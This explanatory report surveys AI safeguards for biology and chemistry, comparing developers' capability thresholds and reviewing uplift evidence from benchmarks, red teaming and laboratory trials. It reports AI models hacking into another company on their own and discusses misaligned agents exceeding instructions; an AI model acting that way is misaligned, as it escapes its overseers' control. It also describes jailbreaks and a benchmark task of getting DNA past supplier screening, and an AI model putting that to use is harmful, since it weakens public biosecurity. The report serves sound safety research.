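# Scaling safeguards as AI becomes more capable in biology and chemistry

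## The risks and the systems that create them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a growing share of the work of biology and chemistry. They answer technical questions, find faults in experiments, design proteins and, in some laboratories, run the equipment. The same abilities could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and a system that can run experiments could also cause harm that nobody asked for. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the chance that a capability leads to harm. These can work inside the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, or outside it, such as vetting users or checking what customers order from DNA suppliers.

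How strong a safeguard needs to be depends on what the system can do, which changes with almost every release. In 2025 several large developers released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by international experts. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said in *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 article in The Irish Times, that scientists had no consensus yet on the level of risk, but that they and policymakers were unprepared for it.

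### Three kinds of system

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text and increasingly work with images and video. They can advise someone who wants to make a weapon by gathering scattered public information, fitting it to that person's situation and suggesting why an experiment failed. They can even pass on some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually acquire only by working in a lab.

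A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, that predicts or designs molecules rather than writing text. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced viable viruses in the laboratory. Nobody has published an equivalent result for a new human pathogen. Design tools take in a sequence or structure and return another one. The input includes no stated purpose to assess, so the refusals that developers train into chatbots work poorly for these tools.

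A scientific agent, usually a language model connected to software tools or laboratory equipment, plans and carries out research steps. Coscientist, an early example built on GPT-4, designed chemical reactions, ran them on automated hardware and then improved them.

These systems are increasingly combined. A user can run a protein design program through a chat window, and an agent can pass the resulting design to a robot. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues noted in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that none of the few published studies had assessed how such combinations change the risk, and the *International AI Safety Report* still found little research on how much easier such combinations make the specialised tools to use. A developer who tests a language model alone may therefore underestimate what it can do once a customer has connected it to other software.

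### Misuse, misalignment and dual use

In misuse, a person intends harm and the system helps. A system's own actions can also cause harm, even when the user is an honest scientist. An agent may make mistakes, such as misreading a result or passing an error to another agent. It may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. People have fewer chances to intervene when a system acts by itself.

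CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar distinction for biology as a whole, between deliberate attacks and accidents during legitimate research. A misaligned agent fits neither description well, because there may be no malicious person and no human mistake. The clearest recent warning comes from computing, where OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, on their own in July 2026. An agent with control of laboratory equipment, or with an account at a supplier, could go beyond its instructions in the same way, with physical consequences. Vetting the user offers little protection in that case, so the safeguards have to limit what the agent can do.

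Misuse is hard to stop because harmful work often looks the same as useful work. Specialists call such work dual-use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about one of the company's models, gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either task could come from a drug company or from an impostor using its vocabulary. A filter strict enough to stop the impostor will also produce false positives by blocking some of the drug company's harmless requests.

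Modern concern about AI and dual use largely dates to a 2022 demonstration in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues rewarded a drug-discovery model for toxicity instead of therapeutic benefit. Within six hours, it had produced 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, some deadlier than known chemical weapons, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). These were designs on a computer, and making any of them would have been much harder.

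### Uplift and the risk product

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with other available resources, usually the internet. Even an alarming answer provides no uplift if the person could have done just as well with a search engine.

Uplift concerns a task, while a decision about safeguards turns on harm. To get from one to the other, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simple product:

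$$\text{risk} = \text{number of attempts} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm}$$

Expected harm depends on three terms: the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt results in an attack, and the damage a successful attack does, counted in casualties for biology. AI's contribution is the difference between expected harm with AI and without it. AI could raise any of the terms. More people might try because an attack now looks feasible, each of them might get further, or a design tool might produce a more harmful agent. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of catastrophic terrorism, also splits expected harm into three parameters, but it rates them using the verbal bands of British intelligence assessments, such as "realistic possibility", rather than numbers.

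An attack's chance of success depends on every stage, because an actor has to get through all of them. The table describes the stages in general terms.

| Stage | Main barrier | Where AI bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Information | Language models already help considerably |
| Acquisition | Access to materials, checks by suppliers | Advice alone cannot supply materials |
| Design and production | Practical skill, specialist knowledge | Troubleshooting by language models, designs from design tools, some execution by agents |
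| Testing | Practical skill, laboratory time | Design tools can predict some properties, and automation can shorten the work |
| Delivery | Physical and operational difficulty | Least studied: Anterola and colleagues found no indicator specific to it |

How much a model adds to the risk depends on which stage it helps with, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an actor has a one-in-two chance of getting through planning and a one-in-ten chance at each of the other four stages. The chance of getting through all five is then one in 20,000. A language model that made success at planning certain would double the overall chance, to one in 10,000. Help that raised the chance at each of the other four stages to two in ten would multiply it by 16, to one in 1,250. So a model can be very good at answering questions about planning and still add little to the overall risk, as long as the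 physical stages stay hard.

That last condition is weaker than it sounds. Some stages can be completed by several routes, and the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance for any single route. If two independent routes each have a one in ten chance of working, the combined chance is almost one in five. Laboratory automation and design tools also turn some physical problems into informational ones, where AI is strong. Anterola and colleagues regard the reassurance offered by the hard stages as a time-limited assumption that somebody has to keep checking.

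The evidence so far suggests that language models help novices more with tasks on a computer than with work in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that modelled parts of a virology workflow. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly increase how often they completed the tasks, though they made modest gains on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks done on a computer, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

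Researchers disagree about the reason for the gap. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which no chatbot can fully supply. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagree with those who find this reassuring and argue that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The testing organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND later analysed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given the novices wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. This matters for forecasting because better models would change little if the novices lacked only practical skill, but would remove whatever part of the gap came from bad advice, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

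### Who gains what

The same model adds different things for different people. Four kinds of actor cover most of the range.

An untrained person lacks nearly everything an attempt requires, so a language model can help greatly with planning. But this person cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one and has no laboratory skill to act on it. The model's larger effect may be to increase the number of attempts, if its fluent, confident answers persuade people to try.

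People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, may gain more. Chan and colleagues reason that people at this level can ask sharper questions and judge the replies. Developers write their lower capability thresholds largely with them in mind.

A well-resourced expert team already has the skill and the laboratory. AI lets it work faster and helps it with troubleshooting and with neighbouring fields that its members do not know. Design tools matter most for such a team because using their output takes expertise, and because a team that could go beyond known agents would increase the potential harm as well as its chance of success.

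A state has specialists, money and sometimes a weapons programme, so its relative gain from AI is small. Chan and colleagues warn that even a modest improvement could matter a lot in absolute terms when combined with a state's proprietary data and advanced infrastructure. The US intelligence community judges in its 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical programmes.

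CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged large-scale biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Non-state groups had tried repeatedly, with limited success because the work is so complex. States, then, have had a high chance of success but made few attempts, while the main protection against small groups has been their low chance of success. AI is more likely to change that low chance than any other part of the risk product.

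The risk of misuse may rise without a dramatic advance at any single stage. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a protein design model, draws on a mathematical argument by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson. They assume that the power of actors follows a power law, with very many weak actors and very few strong ones. Making several steps easier then effectively shortens the chain of steps to causing harm and raises the chance that someone completes it. The conclusion depends on that assumed distribution, and whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or brings in novices is still debated.

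Which safeguards are worth having depends on who the attacker is. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, thinks that safeguards on a model might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme, and that early detection and attribution might do more against such a programme. Insiders pose a different problem, because an employee with legitimate access to a laboratory or a model has already passed the checks meant to keep attackers out.

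### Why biology is harder to test than cyber

A developer can test whether a model can attack computer networks by building a network and letting the model attack it. One such test range, described by Anterola and colleagues, simulates a corporate network with 32 steps between the start and full control. Real incidents provide a further check. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Data like these will eventually reveal whether an estimate of cyber risk is badly wrong.

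Biology has no equivalent, because testing the whole chain would require somebody to make a real biological weapon. No evaluator can run such a test, as Guerra pointed out in The Irish Times. Even a partial test in a wet lab, where people do physical experiments, is slow and expensive. It may also be illegal, since a realistic study of weapons development could breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to argue that success at these is evidence about ability at the real task. They also often withhold details of their results because publishing them could be dangerous.

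Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero, so every term in the risk product for biology is an expert estimate that nobody can check against outcomes. They decline to derive a numerical threshold from the product. It is still useful for working out which stage or actor a new capability affects, but a precise casualty forecast built on it would deserve little trust.

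### How chemistry differs

Developers usually treat chemical and biological weapons together, but the two cause harm differently. A chemical does not reproduce, so the number of people it can injure depends on how much of it someone makes and how well they spread it. When the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, it killed 13 people and injured thousands, but the harm was limited to people the gas reached. A transmissible pathogen multiplies in its victims and can spread far from where it was released, so a small quantity could in principle start a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues therefore want tests of biological models to deal with pandemic agents first. They describe toxins and non-transmissible pathogens as dangerous but self-limited, which makes biological toxins more like chemicals in this respect.

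Because a chemical attacker needs large quantities, more of the difficulty lies in acquiring materials and producing the agent. Governments control many of the precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic agents. A model that designs a new toxic molecule doesn't supply these ingredients, though a design that required only uncontrolled ones would weaken that barrier. Evaluators have also paid less attention to chemical risk than to biological risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so a developer who sets a single threshold for both is relying mostly on evidence about biology.

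## Setting capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are required. When writing one, a developer decides early whether to cover chemistry and biology with a single rule. The large developers publish their thresholds in voluntary policies called safety frameworks. Most of these thresholds concern similar dangers, but they differ in whose abilities count, how much help is too much and how early the safeguards must be in place.

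### How a threshold is built

A usable threshold has four parts: an actor, a task, a baseline and a safeguard. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the actors for the lower threshold, CB-1, are people with basic technical training. The task is to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it. The baseline is what these people could do without the model. If they can do significantly more with the model, Anthropic applies a package of protections called ASL-3.

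The actor and the task have to be considered together, because a model must be more capable to guide a novice through a task than to help an expert with it. Microsoft's thresholds balanced the actor's skill against the task's difficulty. A model reached the "High" level if it gave meaningful uplift either to an expert developing a novel weapon or to someone with a general science education developing a known one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft and the four companies compared below, reproduces these thresholds in its *Issue Brief* (2025).

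No one has defined how much uplift is enough to cross a threshold. Companies call the required uplift "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that each developer has to use its own judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's policy, argues that the company's threshold for novices could mean enabling one novice in 10,000 or all of them.

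The baseline also affects how large the uplift looks. Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of tasks with what was online in 2023, 30% with the tools anyone can use today, including older AI models, and 35% with a new model. The uplift is 25 percentage points against the 2023 baseline but only five against today's. A developer who always compares a new model with the tools available at the time may never see a large increase, even as novices become steadily more capable. Fixing a baseline year prevents this, though the Forum worries that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long term. In 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic's current definition of CB-1 doesn't include a baseline year.

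A fixed baseline is better for judging how much AI has raised the danger overall, while a current one is better for judging how much a particular release would add. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses both. It defines uplift as improvement over a world without generative AI, but when Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google can therefore decide that its own model needs fewer safeguards because a rival's model is poorly protected.

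### Capability, risk and outcome thresholds

The Forum distinguishes four types of threshold. A risk threshold specifies an unacceptable level of danger as a number, such as a yearly probability of an attack above a certain size. It is the most direct measure of what people care about, but in biology the probabilities are expert guesses, so a developer could rarely show whether a model was above or below the threshold. A compute threshold limits the processing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.

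A capability threshold describes something the model can do that would matter in an attack. To set an outcome threshold, developers start with a harm they want to prevent, identify scenarios in which someone causes it, and test how much the model contributes to each. The Forum found that capability thresholds are the most common type for biology. It considers them a reasonable compromise because capability is easier for developers to measure than risk and is a better indicator of danger than computing power.

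Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* takes the outcome approach. It includes an outcome only if evaluators can simulate a plausible path to it, the harm would be catastrophic, existing tools without general-purpose AI could not already cause it, and its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta argues that the outcomes worth preventing change more slowly than models' abilities. But realistic scenarios are hard to write, and omitting one leaves a gap in the tests.

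In practice, these types of threshold overlap. Meta still has to test abilities, such as doctoral-level knowledge of a relevant speciality, to find out whether a scenario has become feasible. Google calls its threshold a capability level but defines it partly by "additional expected harm at severe scale", so using it requires the same estimates that make risk thresholds hard to use.

Despite these differences, the Forum found in 2025 that its members had settled on nearly the same central question: does the model significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with other resources? It advised developers to treat a yes mainly as a reason to assess the model further or strengthen safeguards, since the physical barriers may still stop such people.

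### The thresholds compared

The table compares the chemical and biological thresholds of four companies. OpenAI's safeguard rules come from its *Preparedness Framework*, and its definitions are those the Forum reproduced in May 2025.

| Threshold | Actor | Task | Safeguards required | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections or better | No stage given in the threshold; they cover use of products and theft of the model |
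| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop and use a novel weapon without the rare specialist it would otherwise need | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response | As for CB-1 |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk | Before deployment |
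| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or the model alone with equipment | Expert: develop a highly dangerous novel threat. Model alone: make a regulated or novel biological threat | As for High | During development, whatever the plans for deployment |
| Google tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks that cause significant but not severe harm | Mitigations, a review of the remaining risk and adequate security | Mitigations before external release; security also for further development |
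| Google critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | As for the tracked level, plus a safety case and a recommended security level of 2+ | As for the tracked level |
| Meta CB 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Acquire known medium-impact weapons | Mitigations that reduce risk to "moderate or lower"; tighter control of the model's weights | Before deployment if Meta rates the model High; before further development too if Critical |
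| Meta CB 2 | A well-resourced, highly skilled group | Produce high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones | As for CB 1 | As for CB 1 |
| Meta CB 3 | A highly skilled group with extensive resources | Develop a novel biological agent meaningfully faster | As for CB 1 | As for CB 1 |

Meta uses numbers to describe outcomes, and rates a model High or Critical by how much it contributes to them. A model is High if releasing it could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. It is Critical if continuing to develop it could do so, or if releasing it would uniquely enable a scenario in a way that Meta could not mitigate.

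Google has two kinds of early warning. The tracked level, new in April 2026, covers less severe harm and has its own safeguards. An alert threshold sits slightly below the critical level, and a model that crosses it may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google then analyzes the model more closely and makes a response plan, which may mean applying safeguards or, if the model still looks far from the critical level, moving the alert threshold. At the critical level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

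AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those in a restricted area. Trusted users can be exempted from these checks. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find weaknesses, has experts attack the safeguards, and watches for new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Other controls protect the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic described the planned design as successive layers, so that slower monitoring could catch what the immediate filters missed and staff could then patch the weakness.

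In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. It reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely applicable jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible.

Crossing CB-2, the higher threshold, adds less to Anthropic's own obligations than one might expect. The company plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses. For the industry as a whole, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, with security at roughly level 4 on RAND's scale. It says it cannot commit to that standard alone, and it has dropped its earlier pledge to pause regardless of what competitors do.

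The timing of safeguards matters because a model can be stolen, or misused by staff, before release. OpenAI and Meta each set a threshold at which safeguards must be in place during development. Google requires misuse mitigations only for external releases. Before then, it relies on security, background checks and access restrictions. It can also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers.

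OpenAI's rules are the least settled of the four. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra neared the Critical level for cyber abilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It still used the existing levels on 1 September, when Astra became its first model rated Critical, for cyber rather than biology (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). It rated another model Critical for cyber on 5 November (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

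The process had changed by then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. OpenAI was therefore still using High and Critical late in the year, with more checks around them, but the rewrite could change the table's biological definitions.

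### One model, different answers

Imagine a model that helps a well-funded group of experienced biologists produce a known, high-impact pathogen at scale. Its advice assumes so much knowledge that a science graduate could not use it, and the biologists still do all the laboratory work.

This model fits one of Meta's CB 2 scenarios, so Meta would rate it at least High and could not deploy it without mitigations. It would not reach OpenAI's High level, which concerns novices. It would not reach OpenAI's Critical level either, because the pathogen is not new and people do the work. Google's thresholds concern actors with low to medium resources, and this group is well funded. The biologists have too much training for Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, and a known pathogen falls outside CB-2. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could still add safeguards as a precaution, but their biological thresholds would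 not require any.

If the same model were connected to laboratory equipment and could make a regulated pathogen without human help, it would cross OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers regulated agents as well as novel ones. It would probably cross Anthropic's CB-1, since a user would need much less skill, but still not CB-2. OpenAI would then require safeguards during development, while Anthropic would apply its ASL-3 protections.

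Most general models that help experts this much would probably help novices too, and so cross several thresholds at once. The distinction between helping experts and helping novices matters more for biological design tools, which mainly help experts. If a developer applied a threshold written for chatbots to a powerful design tool, the tool might never cross it.

### How Anthropic rewrote CB-2

Anthropic changed its upper threshold in Version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, contains the earlier wording. Version 3.4 contains the revised wording and lists no changes to this threshold.

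| Element | April 2026 | Since May 2026 | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, from design to use | Harder to meet |
| Weapon | Novel in the heading, but not in the definition | Novel development required | Harder to meet |
| Potential harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to meet |
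| Team | For example, moderately resourced and backed by experts | Well-resourced: for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Slightly easier, if the team brings more of its own skill |
| Baseline | None given | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Easier as models improve, since help from newer models still counts |

Under the new wording, the model must let the team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of that number.

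Each version of the test covers some models that the other does not. The April version could have covered a model that halved an expert team's work on an exceptionally destructive weapon but left the team in need of a specialist. The new version would not cover that model, but it would cover one that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19. The April version would not have covered this second model.

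On balance, the new test is probably harder to meet. Models usually become useful assistants before they can replace a leading specialist, so a developer is likely to see a model give significant help first. The lower bar for harm matters only once a model can do the specialist's part. The new wording is also more concrete, because evaluators can ask which specialist a team would have needed and whether the model did that person's work. They still have to estimate what the team could have done with the models of 2023.

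### Fixed in advance or revised

Thresholds are most useful when a developer sets them before it needs them. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the thresholds, so that it could plan its response. Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a way to address risks that did not yet exist but could emerge rapidly. Strong safeguards take time to build and test. A company that waits until a model is finished also has a commercial reason to set the threshold just above that model's capabilities. Outsiders can also hold a company to a threshold it set in advance.

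Developers write early thresholds when they know least, so keeping them can make a policy more predictable without making it better. In 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped using a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it decided that the level it had chosen did not justify them. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones, because the science could not support such a precise margin.

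Anthropic has since moved further from fixed rules. It now considers a specific list of controls for future models too rigid and prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument. A flexible standard adapts better to new evidence but is easier to satisfy with a weak argument.

Revising a test because a better one exists is therefore easier to defend than revising the definition of the danger. A developer can improve its measurements every few months without changing the actor, task and harm that define the danger. When those have to change, the timing and the reasons matter. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to the policy and publishes a record of them, but in that record it explains the CB-2 revision only by stating that the new wording should "better track the threat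 model of concern".

The revision took effect two weeks before the June 2026 system card in which Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed CB-2. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but changing it so close to a decision may lead people to suspect that the change affected the result. Companies could address this by judging the first model after any such change against both the old and new wording, and publishing both results.

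## Measuring biological and chemical capability

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs evidence of what the model can do and how much it helps people. Evaluators collect this evidence in five main ways. They ask the model sets of questions, give it tasks to do on a computer, have experts probe it, compare how well people do tasks on paper or on screen with and without it, and make the same comparison in a wet lab.

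This order runs roughly from cheapest to most expensive, though writing good questions can cost as much as a laboratory trial. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, puts the cost of the largest laboratory trial so far at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and an estimated cost of about $0.4 million for another set, the Virology Capabilities Test. But evaluators can reuse questions on each new model at little cost. Speed also matters, because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that laboratory trial took four people over a year.

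None of these methods measures risk itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), which sets out the plans of a new group of evaluators, explains that assessing risk also requires specifying who the attacker is and how they would cause harm, and then showing that the measured ability would remove or weaken an obstacle on that path.

### Question benchmarks

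A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to compare models. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), built by SecureBio, measures how well a model can troubleshoot experiments on viruses. It has 322 questions about dual-use laboratory methods, with original photographs and microscope images, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an update on research the Forum has supported.

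The expert baseline came from virologists who answered questions in their own specialities and got about 22% right. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the virologists had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each one, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

The strict format helps explain the specialists' low score. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts and a ten-statement question once in 1,024. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, and METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists.

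A developer can conclude from this that a model answers well-posed troubleshooting questions better than a virologist working alone for half an hour. This doesn't show that the model is a better virologist, because a virologist can also ask a colleague, repeat the experiment or look at the failed sample again. The questions are also in technical language that a novice might not know how to use.

Benchmarks used to be most useful for showing that a model was unlikely to be dangerous. A model that scored far below experts probably could not give expert help, as long as the test measured the relevant ability and the evaluators had elicited the model's best performance. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, so the results can seldom rule out danger. High scores cannot establish danger either, because an attacker may still fail at the physical stages of making a weapon.

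One response is to organize questions by the stages of an attack. Nemesys Insights, a research company, has produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats this way. The results could show which stage most urgently needs safeguards, but they would still measure the model's answers rather than what anyone could do with them.

### Agentic tasks on a computer

An agentic test gives the model tools and asks it to complete a task. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join, writing code for a robot that joins them, and getting a sequence past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Software scored the results against fixed criteria.

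For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who could program and had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience. These experts had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total. On average they scored 33% on fragment design, 22% on screening and 20% on the robot task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got the robot task right in all ten of their runs.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. However, three of the eight models refused every attempt at the screening task. The comparison with experts is also rough, because between nine and 13 people attempted each task and some of their mistakes were in programming rather than biology.

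The team then checked whether success on a computer carried over to real equipment. An older model, o4-mini-high, wrote scripts for a laboratory robot, while a person told the model where the materials were and passed error messages back to it. All three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA.

A result like this is good evidence that a system can perform a specific step with little expert help. It is especially relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers a model that makes a threat by itself. But the three tasks cover only part of one path to a dangerous sequence. The models also did worst on the screening task, which has no published method to follow. Success at standard procedures may therefore be a poor guide to how they would handle a novel problem.

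### Expert red teaming

In red teaming, experts question the model freely and adapt their approach to its answers, so they can find dangers that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum recommends no single script for red teaming, and describes it as a way to explore new risks and test safeguards against an adversary.

A red team needs only one success to prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since other experts with more time might have succeeded. Red teaming without a comparison group is also a poor measure of uplift, and an expert who succeeds may have done so only by knowing what to ask.

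To test whether a language model helps people plan a biological attack, RAND randomly assigned 15 red teams to plan one using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. But with so few teams, the study could have missed a substantial effect, and it used models from the summer of 2023.

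### Controlled trials on paper and on screen

In a controlled trial, some people work with a model and others without it, and the difference between their results is an estimate of uplift. Zhang and colleagues ran such a trial with 57 biology novices, using tasks from eight benchmarks.

Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. Over two months they worked through sets of questions, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer computer task, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed 13 hours.

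Access to models raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is larger because it is a ratio of odds rather than accuracies. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, which put them above the experts.

Models did not help on every task. On a long virology problem, novices without models scored 58% and those with them scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models didn't help here because everyone received the scientific paper the problem was based on. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks came from help with finding and interpreting the right information. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is weak evidence.

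Even with a model's help, the novices often did worse than the models did alone. On LAB-Bench, for example, they scored 42%, while the best model scored 60.5% by itself. Practised users might therefore gain more than these novices did. The novices were also overconfident. When those using models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

This trial supports the claim that models from 2025 greatly helped novices solve difficult biology problems on a computer. It cannot show whether they could have carried out the solutions. The results for the question sets also depend on only ten people.

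Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tested planning on a much larger scale. More than 500 people with limited technical education wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some wrote a plan with a pre-release model, and some wrote one without it. Others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

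The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only radiological plans met this test. Biological plans showed the least uplift of the four types.

Requiring both kinds of improvement guards against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. A model that greatly improved first drafts but did little for revisions would not meet the test. A negative result therefore doesn't show that the model gave no help. The grades are also predictions, because nobody carried out the plans.

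Developers can use the same design to compare two models. In a small trial for Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either an early version of Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that the trial included no laboratory work. Even a larger trial would show only whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3. Both models could help novices much more than the internet alone, and this comparison would not detect it.

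### The 153-person laboratory trial

The strongest evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier wet-lab studies were short or had at most ten participants. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025.

In a randomized trial, 76 people could use the internet and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants received goals and equipment but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

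The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The researchers used a virus that cannot replicate by itself as a safe stand-in for a dangerous one. The table shows numbers of people, converted from the percentages that Active Site, the researchers' organisation, published in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

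| Task | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Succeeded with models too (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Producing the virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

On the main measure, the two groups differed by one success. If one more person with a model had succeeded, the rates would have been almost equal, and if two more had, the models would have appeared to help. Differences this small can easily arise by chance.

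The trial's statistical test would have detected a benefit at the usual 5% level only if about 13 people with models had succeeded, compared with the five who succeeded without them. The models could therefore have doubled the number of successes without producing a significant result.

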